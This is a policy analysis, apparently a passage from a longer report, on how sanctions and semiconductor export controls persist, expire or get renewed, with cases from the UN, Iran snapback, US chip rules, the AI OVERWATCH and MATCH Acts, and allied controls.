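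Russia's ambassador argued that the sanctions had lost touch with reality, burdened ordinary North Koreans and had no provision for change, and that the panel relied on biased information and poor-quality photographs. China's representative agreed that sanctions should not be "set in stone or be indefinite". Their complaint about the lack of change is fair. The Council passed its last North Korea sanctions resolution in December 2017, according to CKPG Today's *Russian veto brings end to UN panel monitoring enforcement of North Korea*, and has neither eased nor tightened the sanctions since. China and Russia vetoed new measures in May 2022, and the United States would not accept the relief they proposed.

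Russia also had a more direct motive. The US representative said the panel had begun in the past year to report on Russia's own violations, while Moscow was buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) calls the veto arguably the third step in a systematic Russian effort to undermine the sanctions.

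In October 2024 eleven governments set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second that October, on North Korean cyber theft and IT workers abroad.

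The new team has no Russian or Chinese member who can soften a draft or block its publication, as sometimes happened with the panel. But it lacks the Council's authority. The panel's experts came from all five permanent members and from other countries, so a neutral government could not easily dismiss its findings as Western claims. The new team consists only of the United States and its partners, so a port official in a country outside that group has less reason to act on its reports, and a government that helps North Korea can more easily ignore them.

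### Iran: relief that needed a vote to survive

In the negotiations over the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran wanted the UN sanctions to end. The United States and its allies were willing to lift them but feared that Russia or China would veto their return if Iran cheated.

Resolution 2231 dealt with this by changing the question the Council would vote on. If a participant in the agreement notified the Council that Iran was in significant breach, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. Otherwise the old sanctions would return automatically, so a permanent member that wanted them back could veto the continuation. Diplomats called this mechanism "snapback".

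Russia and China thus gave up their usual ability to protect Iran with a veto. The power to trigger snapback was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement's formal adoption. This limit probably made the power easier to accept, for the reasons Koremenos gives for finite terms in general. It also gave the states that held the power a deadline for using it.

The United States tried to use the mechanism in August 2020, although it had left the agreement in 2018. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but nearly every other government ignored the declaration. The mechanism could remove the need for a majority, but it still depended on agreement about who had the right to start it.

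France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the agreement, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. By then, Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, although the agreement allowed only 300 kilograms enriched to under 4%. It had also restricted UN inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides did not reach a deal.

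On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

The relief won only four of the nine votes it required, so nobody needed to veto it. If the sanctions had stayed lifted by default, Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to reimpose them, even one backed by all nine opponents of the relief.

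### The dispute over whether the sanctions are back

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European governments could not use the remedy because they had broken the agreement themselves, notably by keeping sanctions on Iran that they had promised to lift in October 2023, and had not completed the agreement's procedure for settling disputes. On 18 October 2025, Iran, Russia and China wrote to the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired with all its provisions.

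The European governments replied that they had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 and had kept their sanctions in 2023 because Iran was already far beyond the agreed limits. The resolution's text supports their position, because it requires only that a participant notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance, and the Council does not have to judge who broke the agreement first. They were also clearly participants, whereas the United States' status was disputed in 2020. The Russian and Chinese argument relies on a general principle of fairness between parties. That principle has some force, but applying it here would let almost any dispute over compliance disable the mechanism.

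The legal answer has limited practical effect. The EU restored its own sanctions within days, while Russia and China said they would not apply the UN's. Both countries also opposed reviving the committee and the expert panel that had monitored the sanctions before 2015. An automatic default can therefore restore a rule over two vetoes, but it cannot make the objecting states enforce it or help staff the bodies that check compliance.

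BIS's suspended rule on majority-owned affiliates works similarly, since it returns on a set date unless BIS acts again. One government decides both the suspension and the return, so there is no dispute over who may trigger the return. Allies relaxing a control together would need to agree beforehand on who may do so.

### Separate defaults for a rule and for its monitoring

A control and the monitoring of it can run on different schedules. In 2025 the Security Council extended the panel that monitors the Sudan sanctions to March 2026, although the sanctions come up for renewal each September. Several members wanted the panel's term to match that of the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Renews Sudan Sanctions Panel for One Year* (2025).

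Matching the dates of the sanctions and their monitor helps only if one vote then decides both. A state that wants to end the monitoring must then also take the blame for ending the sanctions. This works where the sanctions already expire. Where they don't, as with North Korea, matching could mean either making the monitoring panel permanent or giving the sanctions the panel's end date, which Russia had demanded.

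Chip controls have no common monitor for an ally to veto, but they have a similar gap within the United States. The Export Control Reform Act has no expiry date, while BIS depends on annual funding from Congress. When funding lapsed in October 2013, BIS stopped processing ordinary licence applications. The licence requirements stayed in force, so law-abiding exporters had to wait, and BIS had few staff to pursue smugglers. A long funding gap would burden legal trade while weakening enforcement against smuggling.

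Monitoring may also need consent from the country that the control targets. US officials who want to check how a Chinese company uses a licensed item have to arrange the visit with China's commerce ministry. Beijing cannot repeal an American rule, but it can delay the inspections that show whether buyers obey it. BIS can respond by refusing licences by default to companies it cannot check, so that a blocked visit stops the buyer from getting licensed items.

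## What does a change of government do to a control?

A control that persists by default stays in force after an election without a new vote, but it passes to ministers who did not choose it. All five supplier states hold competitive elections, so each will eventually have such ministers. New ministers will not always want a looser policy. Hungary's change of government in April 2026, for example, made it easier for the EU to keep its sanctions on Russia.

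### New leaders and old sanctions

The closest evidence from many cases concerns economic sanctions, which, like export controls, reduce the imposing country's own trade. In *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, McGillivray and Stam (2004) analysed 47 sanctions (272 observations) with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a sanction ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. Sanctions were much more likely to end when a nondemocratic state changed its leader, whether that state had imposed them or was their target. In democracies, a change of leader had no detectable effect.

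They attribute the difference to whose support a leader needs. An autocrat depends on a small group, and a successor who depends on a different group has little reason to continue a quarrel that served the old group. Democratic leaders need support from a large part of the electorate, so their successors face much the same pressures.

The sample is small, though, so the result makes a very large effect in democracies unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. Even if all 47 sanctions ended, at most 17% of the observations record an end. Suppose 40 observations included a new leader in a democracy. At that rate, about seven of them would show an end to the sanctions. If turnover raised the chance of an end by almost half, about ten would, and a difference of three is within ordinary chance variation.

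New leaders also differ in how much they change. The voters and interest groups behind the government stay mostly the same when Japan's Liberal Democratic Party replaces one prime minister with another, but not when a Republican president follows a Democrat. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) separates these cases. It found that democracies' policies on military alliances, UN General Assembly votes and economic sanctions were steadier than other states', even when a leader with different supporters took over. On trade, democracies were as likely to change policy as other states.

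Trade is the exception, which is awkward for chip controls because they serve a security purpose by stopping sales. A new government might treat them like an alliance commitment or like a tariff. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004) had earlier found, more reassuringly, that democracies' trade barely changes when their leaders do. The two results may be compatible, because a test that counts every new leader can miss an effect that appears only when the leader's supporters change too.

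Leeds and Mattes argue that democracies are steadier because the way they select leaders reduces the incentive to change policy and their policymaking rules reduce the opportunity. The second reason holds only where a leader needs others' consent. A US president can change chip controls without Congress's approval, so the average for democracies is a poor guide to how the US, the most important supplier state, will behave.

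### Do expiry dates shorten sanctions?

Researchers at GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, have collected the most detailed data on how sanctions end. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2019) covers more than 290 sanctions by the United States, the EU, the UN and regional organisations. About 85% had been lifted by 2018, but fewer than half ended because the target had made some concession. Sanctions can also end after a change of ruling coalition, which often leads a government to reconsider the costs of a long-running measure.

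Their example is Barack Obama, who lifted sanctions on 44 countries in his first months as president. George W. Bush's administration had imposed them because those countries would not promise to shield Americans from the International Criminal Court. The example also shows a counting problem. According to Attia and Grauvogel's *International Sanctions Termination Dataset*, the dataset has a separate case for each sender and target, so it may record one decision about one policy as 44 endings. The United States had only 150 cases, so that decision could sway any estimate of the effect of turnover.

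In the US, 5% of sanctions decisions contained an expiry date and about 10% a review clause, while most UN decisions had a review clause. US sanctions lasted eight years on average, UN sanctions seven and EU sanctions six. These averages are weak evidence of how such clauses affect duration, because the US, UN and EU respond to different events. Many EU sanctions, for instance, follow coups and end quickly once the country has a civilian government again.

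Attia and Grauvogel's *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (2023) uses a later version of the data, with 399 cases, and senders had lifted more than 73% of them by 2018. The researchers checked the official documents for expiry dates, review provisions and stated conditions for relief. Sanctions lasted significantly longer when the sender changed its goals or had invested in monitoring, and ended sooner when it had said clearly what the target must do. The summary of results does not single out expiry dates. Any effect would be hard to estimate for the United States, since 5% of 150 cases is only seven or eight. It would also be hard to interpret, because governments tend to attach end dates to measures they expect to need only briefly.

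More than 50 of the 109 target countries faced sanctions from several senders at once, and those senders lifted them in the same year in fewer than a third of cases. Allies who impose sanctions together therefore usually lift them in different years. The EU's arms embargo on China, in place since 1989, has neither a review clause nor an end date, and Attia and Grauvogel report that it has practically no effect on EU arms sales there today. Successive governments kept the embargo without having to decide whether to apply it.

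### The Export Administration Act and its stand-in

US export controls on dual-use goods have outlasted every change of president since 1949, although for much of that time the law behind them had expired. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had an end date, and Congress repeatedly failed to renew it in time.

| Period without a statute in force | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 1983 | 7 weeks | Congress extended the act |
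| March 1984 to July 1985 | 15 months | Congress amended and renewed the act |
| September 1990 to March 1993 | 30 months | Congress extended the act |
| August 1994 to November 2000 | 6 years | Congress extended the act for nine more months |
| August 2001 to August 2018 | 17 years | The Export Control Reform Act replaced it |

The act was out of force for about 27 of its 39 years. Exporters still needed licences throughout, because whenever it lapsed the president used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate trade. In August 2001 George W. Bush cited foreign access to US technology, in light of the act's expiry, as part of the emergency, so the lapse itself helped to justify the use of emergency powers.

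An emergency of this kind also lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Bush, Obama and Trump, presidents of both parties, did so every August from 2002 to 2018, 17 times in a row. Although the control was set to expire each year, it lasted as reliably as one with no end date.

The number of parties that had to agree explains much of the difference from the EU. In the earlier model, a single decider who backs renewal 99 times in 100 gets through 17 renewals 84% of the time. Five such deciders who must all agree get through 43% of the time, and 27 get through 1% of the time. The president also had a strong reason to sign, since the alternative was almost no dual-use controls, and nobody could demand concessions in return for the signature.

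Renewing the act itself required the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, and disputes over other matters got in the way. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush vetoed a renewal bill because he objected to its mandatory sanctions over chemical weapons. He had put the controls on emergency powers six weeks earlier, so they stayed in force despite the veto. Members of Congress had meant the act's end date to give them a regular say over the policy, but an end date gives bargaining power only to those who can stop the controls by refusing to renew, and these controls continued without renewal.

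The emergency arrangement was weaker than the act in some respects. Maximum fines were lower for years, and a research group sued to obtain licence records, arguing that the act's secrecy clause had expired along with the act. An appeals court sided with the Commerce Department in 2003.

Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The act has no end date, so the president no longer needs emergency powers to keep dual-use controls in force. The power to control exports persists, but the executive still decides which items to control and how strictly. The act also exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to publish proposed rules and invite comments, so the agency can loosen a control as quickly as it can impose one. BIS relied on this exemption when it extended its suspension of the rule on majority-owned affiliates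 in November 2026.

### Persisting rules that one executive can undo

Since January 2025 the US government has changed course on four chip-related controls, none of which had an end date.

| Control | How it began | What changed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Published rule, January 2025 | BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, May 2025 | 4 months |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Government notice to the company, April 2025 | Government promised to grant licences, July 2025 | 3 months |
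| Presumed denial for chips of the H200's class | Published rule, October 2022 | Case-by-case review, January 2026 | 39 months |
| Rule on majority-owned affiliates | Published rule, September 2025 | Suspension, November 2025 | 6 weeks |

Only the abandonment of the Diffusion Rule fits the usual pattern of a new government dropping its predecessor's policy. The Biden administration published the rule in its last week in office. It capped AI chip exports to most of the world and exempted 18 close partners, including the four other supplier states. BIS abandoned the rule two days before exporters had to comply, but did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. For those 18 months the rule was legally in force but nobody applied it, like the EU's arms embargo on China.

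A control that a government adopts days before leaving office is easy for its successor to drop, because few exporters or foreign governments have adapted to it. The October 2022 rules had been in place for more than two years when Trump returned to office, and he kept their main structure. This fits the idea that controls last longer once people are used to them, though two cases are thin evidence.

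The Trump administration reversed its own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China a few months after announcing it in April 2025, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the export control thresholds. By the time of the reversal, the Chinese government had seen that the policy could change quickly, and it told Chinese companies not to buy the chip. Khawam attributes this more to a wish to protect domestic chipmakers and obtain better chips than to China's stated security concerns. In December, Trump agreed to let China buy the much more powerful H200.

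Studies of turnover would miss this, because the same leader with the same supporters made each of these decisions. A control that depends on one executive's discretion can change when that executive changes their mind, as well as when the government changes.

The H200 opening was large even though the chip stayed on the control list. Khawam estimates that the January 2026 cap on shipments would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. RadarOnline is a tabloid, but the figure comes from records released by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Approvals set only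 an upper limit on sales, and Beijing held back many purchases. Nvidia later said that it had stopped selling the H200 to China.

### What the suspension of the affiliates rule bought

Trump's officials have a case for treating controls as adjustable. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States gains more when Chinese AI runs on American chips than when Chinese firms have to build their own. On this view, strict controls had cost American firms revenue and helped two Chinese chip designers, Huawei and Cambricon, win customers. A government can also trade a control for something it needs. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), Washington suspended the rule on affiliates in exchange for China suspending its limits on exports of rare earth minerals, which American manufacturers find hard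 to replace.

A bargain of this kind depends on the threat of bringing the rule back, so BIS suspended the rule for a fixed term, initially one year, instead of repealing it. Cassidy Levy Kent dates the latest extension of the trade truce to September 2026. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that at the end of October BIS had still not extended the suspension to match. BIS published that extension on 9 November, the day the suspension was due to end. Until then, exporters could not be sure which rules would apply.

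The suspension now ends on 10 January 2027, and China has set a matching date for its own. On 9 November its commerce ministry extended the suspension of its ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Chinese exporters still have to apply for licences to supply them, so China has also relaxed a control without giving it up.

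Both suspensions expire unless renewed, and shorter terms create more opportunities to hold out for concessions, as with the EU's sanctions renewals. Unlike in the EU's case, a failure to agree would bring the controls back instead of ending them, which favours whichever side would suffer less from the other's restrictions.

The administration has also tightened controls. Its November 2026 rule on remote access added controls on advanced chips as well, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A president who dislikes that rule could suspend it in the same way.

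### Taking the decision away from the president

Congress has responded with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would move part of the decision from regulation into statute. Repealing a statute takes the House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoes the repeal. If each of the three independently had a 0.5 probability of backing a change, a president acting alone would change the policy half the time, and all three would agree to change it one time in eight. In practice party loyalty links their decisions, so a statute gives the least protection when one party controls all three.

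Mast introduced the bill in the House, and his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. As Khawam describes that text, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before it approved a licence to export chips like the H200 to China or another "country of concern". Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The department would have to refuse every application for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, and the president could not waive this requirement.

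The committee's text is also meant to stop chipmakers from designing around the limits. Any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached even the lower thresholds would be refused automatically. Nvidia could still sell the H200 after notification, but it could not bring out a new chip of the same power for the Chinese market. The text would cancel existing licences for covered chips and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a national AI strategy.

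The notification procedure comes from US law on arms sales, where it seems to have blocked little directly. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, but none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto them. The informal process that grew up around the law has mattered more. Officials show planned sales to the committees in advance and usually hold one back if a senior member objects. But this depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms for Israel despite such an objection. Khawam doubts that the informal process would develop for chips, since the bill is meant to constrain an administration that opposes it.

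### From two years to eighteen months

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a Senate version on 30 April, with Elizabeth Warren and two other Democrats among its sponsors. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists it as referred to the Banking Committee. In July it entered the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill. The senators cut its ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to the press report in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

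An 18-month ban would leave the present administration much more time to license Blackwell-class sales than a two-year ban would. If the president signed the bill in December 2026 and the ban started then, the 18-month version would expire in June 2028, about seven months before the administration's term ends. The two-year version would expire in December 2028, only a few weeks before the term ends. The start date in the final text could change both calculations.

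If the ban expired, the chips would stay on the control list under BIS's ordinary rules, and the decision to grant licences would return to the executive. Extending the ban would again require approval from the House, the Senate and the president. If each backed an extension with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the ban would continue about half the time. If the ban instead had no end date, and each backed repeal with probability 0.2, also independently, it would end less than 1% of the time.

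The bill's test for less advanced chips seems to have changed as well. When the senators introduced it, the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) described a duty on the Commerce Department to certify two things before exports could go ahead. The buyer must not support a foreign adversary's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber work, and the sale must not harm the US lead in technology. By July, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the department had to certify that the exports would not:

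- undermine US supply or divert the world's foundry capacity;
- violate existing controls on users and uses;
- help unauthorised parties to gain remote access.

Blanket approvals would end, so every export to a country of concern would need its own licence. This comes from the sponsors' summaries, and the legal text may contain more. But the July duties are closer to conditions already in the H200 rule, and Banks's office presents the act as writing that rule into law. An administration that thinks H200 sales do no harm could certify most of them. It would still have to put that judgement in writing, and Congress could later compare it with where the chips went.

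### How the thresholds could change

A threshold in a statute may not keep up with changes in hardware the way one in a regulation can. The January text locks its thresholds for at least 24 months after the administration submits its AI strategy. After that, the Commerce Department could change them if other agencies agreed and it consulted Congress 30 days ahead, submitted an updated strategy and found no adverse effect on national security. This is a form of delegated update with extra checks, which apply whether officials want to raise or lower a threshold. Officials who wanted to cover a new kind of chip quickly would have to rely on other powers.

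Khawam argues that the act should extend the notification procedure to the most advanced chips instead of imposing a ban. He writes that a ban reflects one moment's view of the threat and can last through inertia after the reasons for it have weakened, whereas a procedure can adapt. The history of US controls on communications satellites supports his concern. In the defence bill for 1999, Congress tightened those controls by moving satellites from the Commerce Department to the rules for arms and taking away the president's discretion. The US share of the satellite market later fell, but Congress did not let the president move satellites back until the defence bill for 2013.

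An end date answers part of this objection, since an 18-month ban can last 14 years only if Congress keeps renewing it. The arms-sales record counts against Khawam's alternative, because the formal power to block a sale has never stopped one. For the most powerful chips, a short ban followed by a vote seems the stronger protection, though it gives Chinese buyers and Nvidia's lobbyists a known date to prepare for.

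### Where the defence bill stood in early December

The act's progress depended on private negotiations over the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House approved its version of the 2027 bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That version had nothing comparable to the Senate's chip ban, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Negotiators had to decide whether to include the ban in the final text. In 2025 they had dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

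A year later the politics had changed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in testimony on 1 December that some of the company's chips had reached China, but maintained that it had obeyed the law. The Business Times' opinion piece *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* adds that Republican leaders had reason to settle the terms before Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Similarly, in Bowen and colleagues' model, a party that expects to lose power fixes a policy for its successor. The article also says that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, and that this remains the strongest argument against the bills.

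Individual committee leaders still had to agree to its inclusion, and any of them could have held it up. Eastland reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the talks, that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had been the last to agree, on 3 December. The same package includes the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

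Negotiators had made only minimal changes to the three bills, those people said, and the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months. Leaders had not published the text by 4 December but expected to release it within days. Until they do, nobody outside the talks can check when the ban starts, what the Commerce Department must certify or who may alter the thresholds. Both chambers must then pass the bill and Trump must sign it. He has repeatedly backed keeping Blackwell chips from China, so he may accept the ban more readily than the limits on his discretion over weaker chips.

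## What holds allied chip controls together without a common vote?

If Congress passes the defence bill, it will change American law but not the rules of the other four supplier states. Ministries in The Hague, Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei each decide which chips and tools need a licence, without a common vote or a shared default. Washington has used rewards and threats to keep those decisions aligned.

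### Four sets of national rules

None of the main instruments has an end date.

| Supplier state | Legal instrument | Who can change it | Changes since mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Ministerial regulation under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation | The trade minister | Added older immersion DUV machines (September 2024) and some measuring and inspection tools (April 2025) |
| Japan | Ministry order under the 1949 foreign trade act | The economy ministry | Added technology for gate-all-around transistors and some electron microscopes (2024) |
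| South Korea | Ministry notice under the Foreign Trade Act, plus a law protecting industrial technology | The trade ministry | Came under US rules on high-bandwidth memory (December 2024) |
| Taiwan | Ministry lists under its own Foreign Trade Act | The economy ministry | Added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers (June 2025) |

A Dutch minister can impose export controls almost overnight, without a vote in parliament. On 6 September 2024 the trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced a licence requirement for two older ASML immersion machines, the 1970i and the 1980i, and it took effect the next day. A successor could lift it without a vote too. Japan's ministry moves more slowly because it normally publishes a draft and invites comments. CSIS notes that both countries announced their first controls in March 2023, but Japan enforced them only from July and the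 Netherlands from September, which gave Chinese firms months to stock up.

The Dutch controls have also survived changes of government. Mark Rutte's cabinet wrote the regulation. Dick Schoof's coalition, which included Geert Wilders's far-right party, extended it twice. Rob Jetten's government has kept it in 2026 while campaigning against the MATCH Act. Japan is a weaker test because Fumio Kishida's successors, Shigeru Ishiba and Sanae Takaichi, come from his party. South Korea's presidency changed parties when Lee Jae-myung won it in June 2025, but the country had fewer chip controls of its own for him to reverse.

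Keeping a licence requirement is easier than matching American policy. Kevin Wolf, a former US official who ran export licensing, told the Senate in February 2023 that the reported deal with the Dutch and Japanese lacked three controls found in US rules. It did not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories, restrict named buyers as the Entity List does, or cover the production of chipmaking tools in China. Licensing policy also differed. CSIS cites a July 2023 Reuters report that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial.

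Some of these gaps have narrowed. When CSIS compared the systems in early 2025, no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies by name as the United States had. Taiwan did so that June. Some allies also use laws outside their export control systems. South Korea has repeatedly used its industrial technology act to stop firms from transferring know-how to China, and Taiwan restricts what its citizens and companies may do for Chinese chipmakers.

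Firms can also avoid a control that covers only one country's territory by moving production abroad. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for fluorinated polyimide, hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals sold to South Korea. A World Bank analysis described by CSIS found that Japanese producers moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea. A Japanese toolmaker could in principle do the same, though a factory that makes lithography or etching tools is much harder to move than a chemical line.

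### How an item gets onto the EU's list

EU law lets other member states reinforce the Dutch regulation, but each decides for itself whether to do so. A member state that controls an unlisted item under Article 9 must notify the European Commission, which publishes the national lists. Under Article 10, another member state can then require a licence for the same item if it tells the exporter that the intended use raises a security concern. Germany, for example, would have to decide whether to stop a shipment of optics or lasers that the Dutch would have blocked.

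The EU's common list is much stronger, because it binds all 27 member states. The Commission amends it by delegated act. The European Parliament can block an amendment by a majority of its members, and the Council can block one by a qualified majority.

Until 2025, the Commission's amendments to the EU's export control list mostly copied what Wassenaar and similar regimes had agreed. The 2025 update also added quantum computers, advanced computing chips and several kinds of chipmaking equipment. The Commission's power to amend the list covers commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes, and the Commission treated their support for these proposals at Wassenaar as such a commitment. An exporter could argue that supporting a proposal the regime never adopted does not commit a state to anything. Still, the approach lets the EU adopt, without Russia's consent, controls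 that most Wassenaar members wanted.

The EU list stays in force by default and changes by majority rule, so neither Hungary nor the Netherlands can block an addition or remove an entry alone. A machine on both the EU and Dutch lists would still need a licence if a Dutch minister repealed the national regulation.

National authorities still decide each licence application. A Dutch government that wanted more chipmaking machines sold to China could keep them on the EU control list and approve the export licences, much as Washington did with the H200.

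### Rewards for countries that match

The United States offers countries with similar controls easier access to its technology. In September 2024 BIS introduced new controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and other items, along with a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. The exception lets American firms ship these items without individual licences to countries that BIS judges to have equivalent controls. Japan, Britain and several EU members qualified at the start, but South Korea did not.

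This gave the informal "Wassenaar minus one" approach a practical benefit. BIS judges item by item whether a country's laws are equivalent to US controls. A country that drops a control can lose the exception for that item alone, which keeps the penalty in proportion to the lapse.

A second reward came in December 2024, when BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking tools but exempted about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Firms in those countries did not need American licences under the new provisions. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt. According to CSIS, the rule covered South Korean tools and high-bandwidth memory even when a firm shipped them from South Korea, though the country might be exempted later if it adopted equivalent controls.

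Neither benefit has an end date, but BIS can withdraw both by publishing a rule. An April 2026 House version of the MATCH Act lists "removing existing license exemptions" as one way to pressure allies, so exemptions for allied tools were evidently still in the regulations then.

South Korea's companies depend on a less secure benefit. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China and used to have standing US permission to bring American equipment into them. BIS ended that permission at the end of 2025 and replaced it with one-year approvals, so Washington can ask for something in return each year. This is the same kind of hold-up seen in the EU's sanctions votes, except that here the state asking for the concession also controls what happens if there is no agreement.

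### Pax Silica

The newest common framework, Pax Silica, covers much more than export controls. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to coordinate AI supply chains, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its first signatories included the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026, and the Netherlands joined in June. Taiwan took part in the first meeting as a guest but did not sign.

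The members signed a political declaration that is not legally binding. It commits them in general terms to build trusted supply chains and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. It has no control list and no procedure for deciding whether a member has broken its commitments, so it is even looser than Wassenaar, whose members must notify one another of some export denials.

Membership in Pax Silica has not prevented disputes over export controls. Singapore was among the first to sign, yet in November 2026 BIS made it one of five countries to which advanced chips now need a licence. The Netherlands formally rejected the MATCH Act about five months after joining. Pax Silica may still give the supplier states a forum they have lacked for trading concessions, because it covers investment and minerals as well as technology. There is little public evidence so far that any member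 has changed an export control because of it.

### What the MATCH Act would require of allies

The MATCH Act would replace this mix of rewards and persuasion with a deadline. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, the bill would bar sales of "chokepoint" tools to any buyer in China, including factories that make older chips. It would also restrict all factories run by five Chinese companies: Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

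The House and Senate versions differ in ways that affect how long the controls would last.

| | Senate bill | House substitute | Final version, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | A negotiating period, length unpublished |
| Tools covered by name or code | All immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etch, cobalt deposition and tools for connecting stacked chips | Certain immersion DUV machines and equipment already under strict control | Unpublished |
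| When US controls reach an ally | Agencies certify that diplomacy has failed | Agencies do not certify that all allies comply | After the negotiating period |
| Servicing of machines in China | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence, without an outright ban |
| End date | None | Five years after enactment | Unpublished |

The first column comes from the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The second comes from the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Michael Baumgartner offered in committee in April. The bill he first introduced in the U.S. Congress also gave allies 150 days. A further draft, which he submitted to the U.S. House Rules Committee in June, directed officials to consult allies when choosing which tools and factories to list. The third column follows Eastland,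 whose sources described the negotiators' version before its release.

If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the Senate's basic deadline would fall in May 2027 and the House's longest one in October. Allies would need that time to draft and adopt rules, but Chinese buyers could use it to order machines before the limits took effect. Both texts require US officials, before extending the deadline, to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

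The Senate and House texts also set different defaults for US controls. Under the Senate text, the US extends its rules to an ally only after officials certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially undermine national security, so reluctant officials could hold off the controls by not certifying this. The House text requires US controls unless officials certify that every allied supplier country has complied. Most of those controls would apply only to countries on a list that officials must also send to Congress, so an administration could still slow the process by leaving a country off.

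### How Washington would reach a Dutch machine

The bill covers any foreign tool that contains American content or a chip presumed to come from American technology or equipment. The House text also lets the Commerce Department act indirectly, by restricting how toolmakers may use American components. ASML gets light sources for its DUV machines from Cymer, its subsidiary in California, so restricting that part could block a Dutch machine without American officials having to enforce the rule inside a Dutch factory.

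Both texts exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China. This protects the Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants there, so South Korea and Taiwan have less reason to oppose the bill than the Netherlands and Japan do.

The texts also let US officials lift their controls on goods from an ally that adopts matching ones. If the ally later weakens its controls, officials must restore the US controls within 60 days of finding that it has done so. The House version counts a change in licensing practice as weakening, so it would cover a government that keeps its law but approves nearly every license application. Officials would need the ally's unpublished licensing data to detect such a change.

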